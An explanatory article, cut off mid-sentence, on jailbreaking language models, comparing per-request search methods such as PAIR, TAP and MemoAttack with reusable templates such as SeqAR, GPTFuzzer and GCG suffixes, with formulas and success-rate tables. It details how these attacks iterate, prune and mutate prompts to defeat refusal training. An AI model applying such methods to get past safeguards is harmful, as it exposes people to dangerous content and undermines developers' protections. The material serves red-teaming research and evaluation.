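# Jailbreaking one request at a time and with reusable templates: how far one prompt works across malicious requests

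## What a jailbreak is and what "universal" means

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The word comes from software security, where it means getting past restrictions that a manufacturer has built into a system. Broadly, an attacker can either search for a new prompt for each harmful request, which is called per-request search, or search for a template, which is fixed text with a placeholder for any request. Researchers often call a template "universal" if it works on many requests, but they disagree on how many requests it must work on, and which ones.

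### Refusal training and the attacks on it

Language models learn from text scraped off the internet, a good deal of it objectionable. Developers therefore train them further to decline requests for things like malware or weapons instructions. This refusal training is one part of alignment, the wider effort to make models behave as people intend. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the weakness of refusal training to a conflict between doing what the user asks and refusing whatever breaks the developer's rules. A jailbreak gets the model to put the user's request ahead of those rules, often by placing the request in a context that looks innocent.

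Companies use other safeguards alongside refusal training. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists both refusal training and monitoring among the most common safeguards. In monitoring, a separate system catches harmful output before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such layer on Claude Fable 5, which uses classifiers (smaller AI systems) to monitor exchanges and block those that look dangerous. An attack on a commercial product may have to get past all of these safeguards, while an attack on a model that a researcher has downloaded often faces only the refusal training, so success rates from the two settings are not directly comparable.

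What the attacker can see also matters. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), separates black-box from white-box attackers. Black-box attackers can only send prompts and read the answers, though they may adapt their prompts to the answers or practise on a substitute model. White-box attackers have the model's parameters and gradients (the numbers that show how a small change in the input would change the output) and can use them to optimise a prompt directly.

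Jailbreak prompts come in two styles. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "prompt-level jailbreak" for readable text that works by persuasion or framing. A token-level jailbreak is a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) that an algorithm has optimised and that usually means nothing to a reader. The best-known token-level method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). GCG adds a suffix to the request and keeps swapping tokens in that suffix to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

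Neither distinction determines whether a jailbreak works on one request or many. PAIR, Chao and colleagues' method, produces readable prompts for one request at a time. An attacker model (a language model that writes candidate prompts) revises the prompt after each failure. People also share readable prompts on forums, and most of these are reusable templates. GCG can optimise a suffix for one request or a single suffix for a whole batch.

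### What counts as success

The judge that decides whether an answer counts as a jailbreak can be a person, a rule that looks for refusal phrases, or another model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the judge records a success, so it depends on which judge is used.

Chao and colleagues measured how much judges differ by running six automated judges on 100 pairs of prompts and answers that three experts had labelled. About half the pairs were jailbreaks. OpenAI's GPT-4 matched the expert majority on 88% of pairs. It wrongly flagged 16% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 7% of the real successes. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, wrongly flagged only 7% of the failed attacks but missed 47% of the real successes. If an attack truly succeeded on half of all requests, these error rates would produce an ASR of about 55% with GPT-4 as the judge and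 about 30% with Llama Guard. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard for their experiments because they preferred to undercount successes.

What the judge reads also matters. Xu and colleagues compare the answer with the original request, without the jailbreak prompt, because a heavily rewritten prompt may no longer show what the attacker wanted. Chao and colleagues give their judge the full prompt for context. Studies also differ in how useful an answer must be to count as a successful jailbreak. Yu and colleagues count any answer that is not a refusal, even an empty one. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of commercial models by the safety organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) require an answer to comply, stay on the subject of the request and contain at least half of the harmful content on a checklist written for that request. Measured against human labels on 600 answers,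 their judge counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes.

### One prompt for each request, or one template for all

Let Q be a set of requests, M the target model (the model under attack) and J the judge, with J(q, r) = 1 when answer r is a success for request q. Per-request search succeeds on the whole set if

∀q ∈ Q ∃p : J(q, M(p)) = 1

In words: for every request there exists some prompt that works. Write T(q) for the text of template T with request q in its placeholder. A template succeeds on the whole set if

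∃T ∀q ∈ Q : J(q, M(T(q))) = 1

The universal claim is that there exists one template that works for every request. Swapping "there exists" and "for every" gives the weaker claim that for every request there exists a prompt that works. A universal template supplies a working prompt for each request, so the first claim implies the second. The reverse does not hold, just as a building can have a key for every door but no master key.

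Hardly any template works on everything, so what researchers can usefully report is a share. The universality of T on Q is its ASR over that set:

U(T) = (1/|Q|) × Σ J(q, M(T(q))), summed over all q in Q

The figure means little without Q. Someone who has adjusted a template until it works on 25 requests has shown only that it works on those 25. To test whether their suffixes work more widely, Zou and colleagues also score them on held-out requests, which were not used to create the suffixes.

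Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak as a transformation that turns a harmful request into a prompt. If any transformation is allowed, the template problem is no different from jailbreaking one request at a time. An attacker could run a separate search for each request and call the list of results T, which would satisfy the template formula without being a template in the usual sense. The two problems differ only if T has to be the same text each time, with nothing changing except the request in the slot. That text can be long, and it may include demonstrations, which are example exchanges that the target model is meant to continue in the same pattern.

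The label "dynamic" can mislead because papers define it differently. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) uses "fixed template" for constant text with a slot, and "dynamic template" for a setting that a language model writes afresh around each request. A dynamic template in this sense is a series of separate prompts. Timm and colleagues call an attack dynamic if it searches repeatedly against a live target, and static otherwise. By their definition, a language model's one-off rewrite of a request is static, even though it produces different text every time.

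A small invented example shows how far apart the resulting numbers can be. Three templates face five requests:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | success | success | success | failure | failure | 60% |
| T2 | success | failure | failure | success | failure | 40% |
| T3 | failure | failure | success | failure | success | 40% |
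| At least one of the three | success | success | success | success | success | 100% |

There are three correct ways to summarize success in this table. The best single template works on 60% of requests, so none works on all of them. The mean across templates is 47%, which is what an attacker who picked a template at random could expect. Union success, the share of requests on which at least one template works, is 100%.

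Only the 60% measures how universal a single template is, and it is slightly inflated if the same five requests were used to pick T1 as the best template. Reaching 100% also takes more queries (calls to the target model). An attacker who tries T1, then T2, then T3 needs eight queries to get through the five requests, and must be able to recognise a failure to know when to try the next template.

Zou and colleagues found the same gap in practice. They tried four suffixes, one of them made by joining the other three, on 388 requests. Against PaLM-2, a Google model, the best single suffix had an ASR of 36.1%, while at least one of the four worked on 66.0% of requests. Mistaking the second figure for the ASR of one suffix would nearly double the result. On GPT-4 the figures were 34.5% and 46.9%.

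Success rates for per-request search always measure something close to union success. PAIR, for example, may try up to 90 prompts on a request, which counts as a success if any of them works. That percentage measures something different from the attack success rate (ASR) of one unchanged template.

### Many requests and many models

Universality is how well one jailbreak prompt works across different requests to the same model, and transfer is how well that prompt works on other models. The two are easy to confuse because attackers want both and Zou and colleagues put both in their paper's title.

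Universal attacks and transfer are both older than chatbots. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) traces the universal attack to a 2017 paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, on a perturbation that causes errors on any input it is added to. Transfer lets an attacker optimise a prompt on an open model, where they have white-box access, and then use the same prompt against a closed commercial one.

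A jailbreak can transfer to another model without being universal across requests, and vice versa. Chao and colleagues took prompts that PAIR had found against GPT-4, each written for one request, and sent them to other models. On GPT-3.5, 65% still worked, and on Claude 2 none did. A suffix that Zou and colleagues optimised on open models worked on 47.4% of their test requests on GPT-3.5 but only 1.8% on Claude 2. The suffix and the requests were the same in both cases, so a jailbreak's universality has to be stated separately for each model.

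### The definitions in use

The loosest definition concerns only the form of the prompt. Chao and colleagues call jailbreaks shared on the website Jailbreak Chat universal because they provide "a template for any behavior". All three templates in the table above meet this definition, and so would a template that never worked. In practice, the ten popular templates that Chao and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 0% on the open model Llama-2.

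*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) adds a condition about effort. Under its definition, a method is universal if it can build a prompt for any harmful intent by inserting that intent into a template with a simple procedure, without further help from a person or an AI. This excludes PAIR, which needs an attacker model and feedback from the target for each new request. Templates are worrying in practice because anyone who has one can reuse it with almost no effort, and the definition captures this. It still sets no minimum for how often the prompt has to work, and T1, T2 and T3 all pass again.

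Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, treat universality as a matter of degree. They score each suffix from 0 to 1 by its success rate over 741 harmful instructions. T1 would score 0.6 and the other two 0.4. They score every suffix this way, even those they optimised for a single request. This is the most informative of the definitions, because a reader who has the score can check it against any cut-off, while knowing only that a suffix met a cut-off is not enough to work out its score.

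Yu and colleagues use two cut-offs. They collect five answers per request from each of three models and have people grade every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a detailed response). They call a prompt universal if, on average, more than half of its answers are not refusals and the highest grade among the five answers averages more than 1.0 across requests. T1 would pass the first cut-off and the others would not. The second cut-off is low, because a grade of 1 means the answer contains no useful information. Averaging over models also mixes universality with transfer. A prompt with success rates of 80%, 70% and 10% on the three models averages 53% and passes the first cut-off, though it hardly works on the third model.

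The cut-off of Timm and colleagues is less strict than it looks. It is an ASR above 75%, which none of the three templates reaches, but a jailbreak only has to meet it in one of five areas of misuse (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Each area has 72 requests, so a jailbreak could qualify with 55 successes in one area, just 15% of the full set of 360. Their strict judge makes qualifying harder because it misses almost a quarter of real successes. If those misses fell evenly, a template that worked on every request in an area would register about 76% and barely pass. Their counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for the areas tested, but they use "universal" to mean broad within a subject.

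AISI sets no numerical threshold for calling a jailbreak universal. Its report defines universal jailbreaks as attacks that work "across a range of malicious requests for a given model", so they don't have to transfer to other models. The summary in AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* refers instead to a range of harmful request categories. That is a broader claim, and the headline example in both documents comes only from biological misuse. AISI also requires the jailbroken answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, which a success rate alone doesn't measure.

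These differences had practical consequences in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 over a reported jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model. The company had an obvious interest in that distinction. Its definition of "universal" also referred to a wide range of cyber capabilities without specifying how wide.

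Anthropic later drafted a severity scale that treats universality as a matter of degree, scoring a jailbreak's breadth by how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works on. The other three scores measure the capability an attacker gains, the effort needed to use the technique and how easy it is to obtain. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability gets zero for breadth, but assessors can still raise its overall rating if the vulnerability is serious enough.

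## Experiments that search for a prompt for each request

Most work on per-request search starts from PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. Chao and colleagues built it in 2023 to automate how a persistent person writes a prompt, reads the chatbot's refusal and writes a better prompt. Later methods keep this loop but change how widely it searches or what information it stores.

### How PAIR works

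One round of PAIR has four steps:

1. The attacker model reads the request and its instructions, and writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target model answers the prompt.
3. The judge scores the answer as a success or a failure.
4. After a failure, the prompt, answer and score go into the attacker model's history, and it writes another candidate.

Only the attacker model receives this history. The target model gets each candidate as the start of a new conversation, so a successful prompt has to work without earlier messages. With each new prompt, the attacker model also writes a short assessment of what to improve.

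Chao and colleagues call a series of rounds a stream. PAIR runs N streams side by side, each for at most K rounds, so it sends at most N × K queries per request. Increasing N (breadth) gives it more starting ideas, and increasing K (depth) allows more revisions of each idea. Chao and colleagues settled on 30 streams of at most three rounds, or at most 90 queries. Most successes came in the first or second round, and in streams of more than 50 rounds the attacker model got stuck in a loop. The streams use three sets of attacker instructions, based on role-play, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority.

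PAIR writes each prompt for one specific request. The attacker model's instructions include that request, and it revises the prompt based on the target model's answers. PAIR begins the next request with an empty history. A 48% success rate on 100 requests therefore means that PAIR found 48 separate prompts, and doesn't show whether any of them would work if its request were replaced with another.

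### PAIR's results in 2023

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on 100 requests, ten from each of ten categories of harm, against seven target models. The attacker model was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model.

| Target model | ASR | Queries per success, as reported | Queries per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | about 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | about 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | about 120 |
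| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | about 120 |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | none | none |

The reported query counts cover only the requests on which PAIR succeeded. The last column adds 90 queries for every failed request, so it is closer to the number of queries an attacker with a list of requests would use. The correction is small for Vicuna and very large for Llama-2. On Vicuna, a success took about half a minute and cost three cents.

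PAIR failed almost completely on Llama-2 and the two Claude models, and Chao and colleagues attributed this to extensive safety training. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) later found in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that only four of 29 target models resisted attacks much better than their general ability predicted, and all four were early Llama models. One likely reason is that Llama-2 refuses too many requests in general, sometimes including harmless ones.

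The choice of attacker model also mattered. With Vicuna as the target, the ASR fell from 88% to 78% when Vicuna replaced Mixtral as the attacker, and to 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's own safety training got in the way. Taking the example prompts out of the attacker's instructions cut the ASR from 93% to 76%. (The 93% comes from the full method with the same attacker and target that scored 88% in the main experiment, so a difference of a few points between methods may mean little.)

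### Branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's separate streams into a tree. In its method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the attacker model writes four variations of each prompt instead of one. TAP prunes these variations both before and after querying the target model. An evaluator model first deletes those that no longer make the original request. The target model answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10, and TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round. The search ends when an answer scores 10, which counts as a jailbreak, or after ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one variation per prompt and no pruning.

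On 50 requests, TAP had a higher ASR than PAIR against all nine target models. TAP reached 90% on GPT-4, 84% on GPT-4 Turbo and 94% on GPT-4o, compared with 60%, 44% and 78% for PAIR. TAP also usually needed fewer queries. Counting failed requests, it averaged 16 queries per request on GPT-4o, and PAIR averaged 40. On Claude 3 Opus, however, TAP used 116 queries per request and PAIR used 55, so some of TAP's gain in ASR, from 24% to 60%, may come from trying more often. On Llama-2, TAP succeeded on two of the 50 requests and PAIR on none.

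Mehrotra and colleagues also removed each part of TAP in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the ASR dropped from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times per request to make up for its smaller size. Without the first pruning step, the ASR was 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Pruning raises the ASR as well as reducing the number of queries because TAP keeps only ten prompts per round, and off-topic prompts can take the place of useful ones.

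One weakness of these experiments is that GPT-4 both guided the search and graded the results. If a search stops at the first answer its judge accepts, each extra try is another chance for it to stop at an answer the judge wrongly accepted. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore also labelled answers by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, and got similar results.

TAP doesn't always outperform PAIR. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US criminal law, PAIR drew answers from two small open models that were much more harmful than those TAP drew. On one of these models, Gemma-2B, TAP barely improved on the baseline.

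### How much the settings matter

PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 was 48% in Chao and colleagues' main experiment and 60% in Mehrotra and colleagues' comparison, but the two experiments used different requests, attacker models, judges and versions of GPT-4. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, held those things constant and varied only PAIR's own settings. They ran the three sets of attacker instructions for one, two and three rounds, on 100 requests and two small open models. Each run used a single stream, so the results are not comparable with those of the full 30-stream method.

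| Attacker instructions | Mistral-7B, 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | Qwen3-0.6B, 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% | 28% | 53% | 61% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| Authority endorsement | 24% | 47% | 69% | 35% | 61% | 75% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% | 66% | 88% | 93% |

PAIR's attack success rate on Mistral-7B ranged from 17% to 69% across the nine settings, with a mean of 39.7%. On Qwen3-0.6B, the mean was 51.6% and the best setting reached 75%. Union success after three rounds was higher than the best single setting by 19 percentage points on Mistral-7B and 18 on Qwen3-0.6B.

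Maple and colleagues take this gap to mean that the three sets of instructions are complementary, each succeeding on requests where the others can't, but their data don't establish that. Using all three sets takes up to three times as many queries, and attacker models write something different each time they run, so running the best set three times might have done just as well. The study doesn't include that comparison. If the three sets had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on about 93% of requests on Mistral-7B and 96% on Qwen3-0.6B, slightly more than the measured figures.

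Feedback from failed attempts helped the attacker model on Mistral-7B. Three independent tries that each succeed on 24% of requests could together succeed on at most 56%, but three rounds with feedback reached 69%. On Qwen3-0.6B the corresponding figures were 73% and 75%, which are too close to show much. With at most three queries, three rounds with the authority instructions did better on both models than one round with each of the three sets of instructions.

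Chao and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They preferred breadth, and in their tests on Vicuna, role-play was the strongest approach, accounting for 82 of the 88 successes, while authority endorsement was typically the weakest. Maple and colleagues used a different attacker model and different targets, and authority endorsement worked best every time. The best setting for PAIR may depend on the attacker and target models.

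Results can differ even more between whole test set-ups. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), TAP had an ASR of 36% on GPT-4o and 34% on Llama-2, whereas Mehrotra and colleagues had reported 94% and 4%. The original results have been reproduced closely under the original conditions. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into working code, and matched the requests, target model and judge of each original experiment as closely as possible. PAIR had an ASR of 64% on GPT-4, compared with a published 62% for that set of requests, and TAP had an ASR of 86% on GPT-4o.

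A single published ASR for PAIR or TAP therefore describes one set-up. It may overstate the method's usual success rate, because researchers tend to report their best setting. It may also understate how many requests an attacker could jailbreak by trying several settings. The full version of PAIR partly avoids the second problem because its 30 streams already mix all three sets of instructions.

### Keeping strategies between requests

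PAIR and TAP start from scratch on each request. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) introduced a method that keeps a library of strategies that worked on earlier requests and gives them to the attacker model for each new one. Methods of this kind fall between per-request search and templates, since they reuse strategies but write a new prompt for each request.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced MemoAttack in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*. It records how often each strategy in the library has helped, favours those with good records and drops those that stop working. They compared it with AutoDAN-Turbo and TAP on 150 requests and three open models, allowing each method up to 80 attempts per request.

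| Method | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.1 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoAttack | 95.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.3% | 78.0% | 81.3% |
| TAP | 54.7% | 57.3% | 52.7% |

Memory accounts for part of MemoAttack's lead. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the ASR on Qwen3.5 fell from 93.3% to 72.0%, and the average successful search took 25 attempts instead of 12. But 72.0% is well above TAP's score, so other features of the method must matter too. The way MemoAttack picks strategies from memory also matters, since picking them at random gave an ASR of only 78.7%.

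In a longer run of 400 requests on Qwen3.5, the average number of attempts per request fell from 19.7 over the first 50 requests to 10.9 over the last 50. The requests were in random order, so the later ones are unlikely to have been easier. This is some evidence that the same weaknesses can be exploited across different requests, which a template would also need. The run did not measure universality, because the attacker model wrote new text for every request and could try up to 80 times.

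It is less clear that AutoDAN-Turbo's version of memory improves on a search without memory. Panfilov and colleagues cite a direct comparison from 2025 by Havaei, Wu and Liu in which TAP did better than AutoDAN-Turbo. Zhang and colleagues' own results for TAP were also unstable. When they split their 150 requests into three random sets of 50, TAP's ASR had a standard deviation of 22 to 23 points between sets, about three times what chance alone would produce. Many comparisons in this field, including the main one between TAP and PAIR, use a single set of 50 requests.

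### Results on newer models

The original PAIR and TAP papers tested models from 2023 and 2024. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo on four recent models, with 50 requests each. Their judge counted an answer as a success only if it complied fully and gave specific, usable content.

| Method | Qwen3.7-Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
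|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 16% | 4% | 48% | 6% |
| TAP | 8% | 12% | 96% | 14% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 10% | 4% | 34% | 6% |

Three of the four models resisted all three methods fairly well, but TAP succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost every time. Other tests show a similar spread. *aiXamine* (2026) rates models for robustness under PAIR on a scale where higher is safer. Claude 4.5 scored 96, GPT-5 75, Grok 4.1 38 and Gemini 3 20. The small open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 99, so age and price don't explain these differences.

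*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that TAP succeeded in 5.0% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and PAIR in 4.7%, though the PAIR run covered only about half of the planned subcategories of harm. An attempt counted as a success if four of five judges agreed that the answer was harmful. PAIR and TAP results are usually reported as the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded, which could be considerably higher.

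One reason for the low scores may be that the attacker models have fallen behind. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP and two other attacks with more than 600 combinations of attacker and target model, after removing the attackers' own refusal training. They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and defined the gap between attacker *a* and target *t* as

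δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The ASR rose with δ along an S-shaped curve. For the median target model, the curve is

logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79

On this curve, an attacker model as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests, while an attacker scoring 50% on MMLU-Pro succeeds on about 6% against a target scoring 75%. A test that pairs a 2023 attacker model with a 2026 target may therefore measure the attacker's ability more than the target's defences. These success rates are already generous, because they are for the best of the four attacks with up to 25 tries per request. The curve is only a rough guide, because general ability is a stand-in for how well a model attacks or defends, and the early Llama models don't fit it.

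A low score for one method is also weak evidence that a model is safe from others. Fang and colleagues found that TAP never succeeded on GPT-5.1, while another published attack had an ASR of 94% on the same model. Ma and colleagues had a coding agent rewrite existing attacks in response to their failures, which raised TAP's ASR on GPT-5.6 Luna from 14% to 92%. The rewritten TAP also worked on new requests and on three models not used in the rewriting, with ASRs of 66% to 80%. The rewriting barely helped PAIR, whose average ASR over the four models in the table rose from 18.5% to 22.5%, and it made AutoDAN-Turbo worse.

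Ma and colleagues then let an agent choose among all the rewritten attacks and adapt them to each request, with at most ten queries per request. The agent succeeded on all 50 requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% of them against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. So per-request search can still work on recent models with few queries, although the ten-query limit counts only calls to the target model, not the agent's own computation.

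## Experiments that make one template and test it on unseen requests

PAIR and its successors run a new search for every request, while a template search runs once on a set of training requests and produces a template that anyone can reuse on other requests with one query each. The real test of a template is how well it works on held-out requests.

### How a placeholder changes the search

In a template search, the request sits in a placeholder that the method leaves alone, and only the text around it varies. To score a candidate, the method inserts each training request in turn, queries the target model and averages the judge's verdicts. With n training requests q₁ to qₙ, the aim is to find

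T* = argmax over T of (1/n) × Σ J(qᵢ, M(T(qᵢ))), summed over i = 1 to n

The search maximises the universality U(T), defined earlier, on the training requests. If n = 1, the sum has a single term and any text that works on q₁ is a solution, so the problem becomes per-request search with the wording of the request fixed. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a toolkit for optimising prompts, also uses one formula for both problems, a sum over N inputs in which N can be 1.

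Averaging over n training requests means that scoring each candidate template takes n queries instead of one, but the score carries more information. With 20 training requests, a template that works on three of them scores higher than one that works on two, whereas a yes-or-no verdict on a single request can't distinguish a template that almost works from one that is far from working.

### How SeqAR searches

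*SeqAR* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) builds a template that asks the target model to play several invented characters in turn, each of whom answers the request separately. The search changes only the characters' descriptions.

An attacker model writes a new character after seeing some earlier ones and their scores. SeqAR puts the new character into the template, tests it on the target model with each of 20 training requests, and scores it on the results. The best characters so far become the examples for the next round. After a set number of rounds, SeqAR keeps the highest-scoring character and searches for a second to add after it, testing the two together. It adds up to three characters this way, then shortens the sequence to the length that scored highest. A full search takes 2,400 queries, enough to try 120 characters on all 20 requests.

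With Llama-2 as the target, Yang and colleagues varied how many scored examples the attacker model sees and ran each setting three times. The mean ASR rose up to four examples and then fell, so they used four. Only the attacker model sees these examples; putting demonstrations in the target model's prompt is a separate technique. The search starts from one simple character. Llama-2-7B, a small open model, was good enough as the attacker, and replacing it with GPT-3.5 didn't help.

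The judge splits each answer by character and records a success if any one character's part is harmful, so a single query can contain three attempts. This is still one unchanged template, but part of its success resembles union success. The judge seems reliable. On a labelled test set, it wrongly marked 9.6% of failures as successes, compared with 28.0% for GPT-4. When people graded the main results by hand, they got the same ASR as the judge for each of the four target models.

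### SeqAR's results on held-out requests

SeqAR's headline ASRs are 92% on Llama-2, 86% and 88% on two versions of GPT-3.5, and 60% on GPT-4. They come from 50 requests that include the 20 used in training. Yang and colleagues also report the two groups separately, along with results on four further sets:

| Test set | Requests | Mean | Llama-2 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 (June) | GPT-3.5 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
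| Training requests | 20 | 85% | 100% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Held-out, same 50 | 30 | 79% | 87% | 60% | 83% | 87% |
| Rest of AdvBench | 470 | 81% | 95% | 62% | 77% | 90% |
| GPTFuzzer's questions | 100 | 88% | 91% | 71% | 97% | 92% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 70% | 74% | 51% | 78% | 76% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 67% | 81% | 39% | 70% | 78% |

The first three sets all come from AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues assembled for GCG. Within AdvBench, moving from training requests to unseen ones lowers ASR by only about five points. ASR drops more on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two later collections. Unfamiliar requests can't fully explain this drop, because GPTFuzzer's questions were just as new to the search and the mean ASR on them was higher than on the training requests. The sets probably differ in how hard their requests are to jailbreak, so a template's held-out ASR is hard to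 interpret without knowing the test set.

None of these results shows a strictly universal template. Only the Llama-2 template worked on every request in a set, and that was the set used to make it. Each target model had its own template, so the mean column averages over templates as well as targets. Templates were less effective on models they weren't made for. On Llama-2, the template made for GPT-4 worked on 44% of the 50 requests, while Llama-2's own template worked on 92%.

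SeqAR could use up to five characters on the newer models. It reached 78% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% on GPT-4o and 40% on Llama-3, again on the 50 requests that include the training set.

Because a reusable text is fixed, defenders can also tailor a defense to it. A general reminder to behave responsibly, placed around the user's message, cut SeqAR's mean ASR on the original four models from 82% to 38%. A reminder tailored to SeqAR's characters cut the mean to 26% and the ASR on GPT-4 to 2%. It did little on Llama-2, where the ASR stayed at 82%. Such reminders can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

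### How much the search contributes

Some of a template's success may come from text that a person wrote and the search never touched. SeqAR's template contains two fixed instructions about how the answer should begin, one for the whole answer and one for each character. Yang and colleagues removed them with Llama-2 as the target:

| Version of the template | ASR on Llama-2 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 92% |
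| Without the instruction for the whole answer | 57% |
| Without the instruction for each character | 62% |
| Without either | 2% |

The characters that SeqAR used its queries on therefore achieve almost nothing without the fixed text, but the fixed text isn't enough either. Having different characters in one prompt matters more than length. With one character in the template, the ASR was 54%. Doubling the length of that character's description left it at 54%, and entering the same character twice raised it to 64%.

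Combining the characters in one template also worked better than using them separately. When Yang and colleagues gave each character its own template and counted a success if any of these templates worked, the ASR was 36 points lower than with the combined template. Reversing the order of the characters in the combined template lowered the ASR by only about 10 points. They attribute the gain to the extra characters distracting the target model from the harmful request.

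As a control that more studies could use, Ben-Tov and Sharif took a published handwritten template and put meaningless filler where an optimised string would normally go. On Gemma-3-12B, the template with filler scored 72% on 100 held-out requests, and the filler alone scored 2%. (Their score averages how harmful each answer is, so it isn't quite an ASR.) Optimising a string inside the template for one request added at most about six points. When they optimised for ten requests at once, two of the template-based variants did worse than the template with filler. Someone who saw only the final score might credit the optimiser with success that came almost entirely from the handwritten template.

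### Mutating templates that people wrote

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs and keeping the ones that expose new faults. GPTFuzzer starts with a pool of 77 human-written templates, called seeds, each with a placeholder for the request. In each round, it picks a template from the pool and has ChatGPT write a new one in a similar style, merge it with another, add text to it, shorten it or rephrase it. A new template joins the pool if it works on at least one training question.

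The choice of which template to alter next is a trade-off between building on past successes and trying neglected options. A standard rule scores each template as

score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (k + 1))

where r̄ is the template's average success so far, k is how often the method has picked it, N is the number of rounds and c sets the balance. The second term is large for templates that have had few chances. GPTFuzzer applies a version of this rule to a family tree of templates, with a penalty for long lines of descent so that one family doesn't take over. On Llama-2, the best template found this way worked on 60% of 100 questions, against 55% with the standard rule and 37% with random picks. Using only one of the five operations gave between 23% (shortening) and 47% (merging).

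Yu, Lin and colleagues ran the search with one training question and with 100, which shows how much less often a template works when questions have to share it. On Llama-2, at least one of the 77 human templates worked on 54 of the 100 questions. They ran a separate search for each of the other 46, starting from the five best human templates. All 46 searches succeeded, after an average of about 22 queries, so every question had some template that worked on it. They then searched from the same five seeds for a template to serve all 100 questions, with 50,000 queries, enough to score 500 candidates. The best single template worked on 57% of the questions, and the best five together on 96%. Starting from all 77 seeds instead gave the 60% reported above for the best single template, and 87% for the best five.

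Those figures come from the questions used in the search. Yu, Lin and colleagues also made templates on ChatGPT, Llama-2 and Vicuna at once, picked the five with the best training scores, and tested them on 100 new questions from the same sources. At least one of the five worked on every question on ChatGPT, about 90% on Claude 2, about 80% on the largest Llama-2 model, and just over 60% on GPT-4. So the templates carried over to new questions. But these figures count a question as a success if any of the five templates worked, so the best single template can't have done better and may have done much worse. ChatGPT was also an easy target, since one of the human seeds already worked on 99 of the original 100 questions.

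Later studies got much lower scores from GPTFuzzer. Yang and colleagues found that its best template worked for 12% of their 50 requests to Llama-2. They gave it 2,400 training queries instead of 50,000 and left Llama-2's official safety instructions switched on. Having fewer queries might alone explain much of the difference, because GPTFuzzer depends on trying many variants.

### One suffix for many requests

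GCG's version of a template puts the request first and the fixed text after it. Zou and colleagues don't ask a judge to score candidates during the search. They use a loss, a number that falls as the target model becomes more likely to open its answer by agreeing. For a suffix s and requests q₁ to qₙ, the objective is

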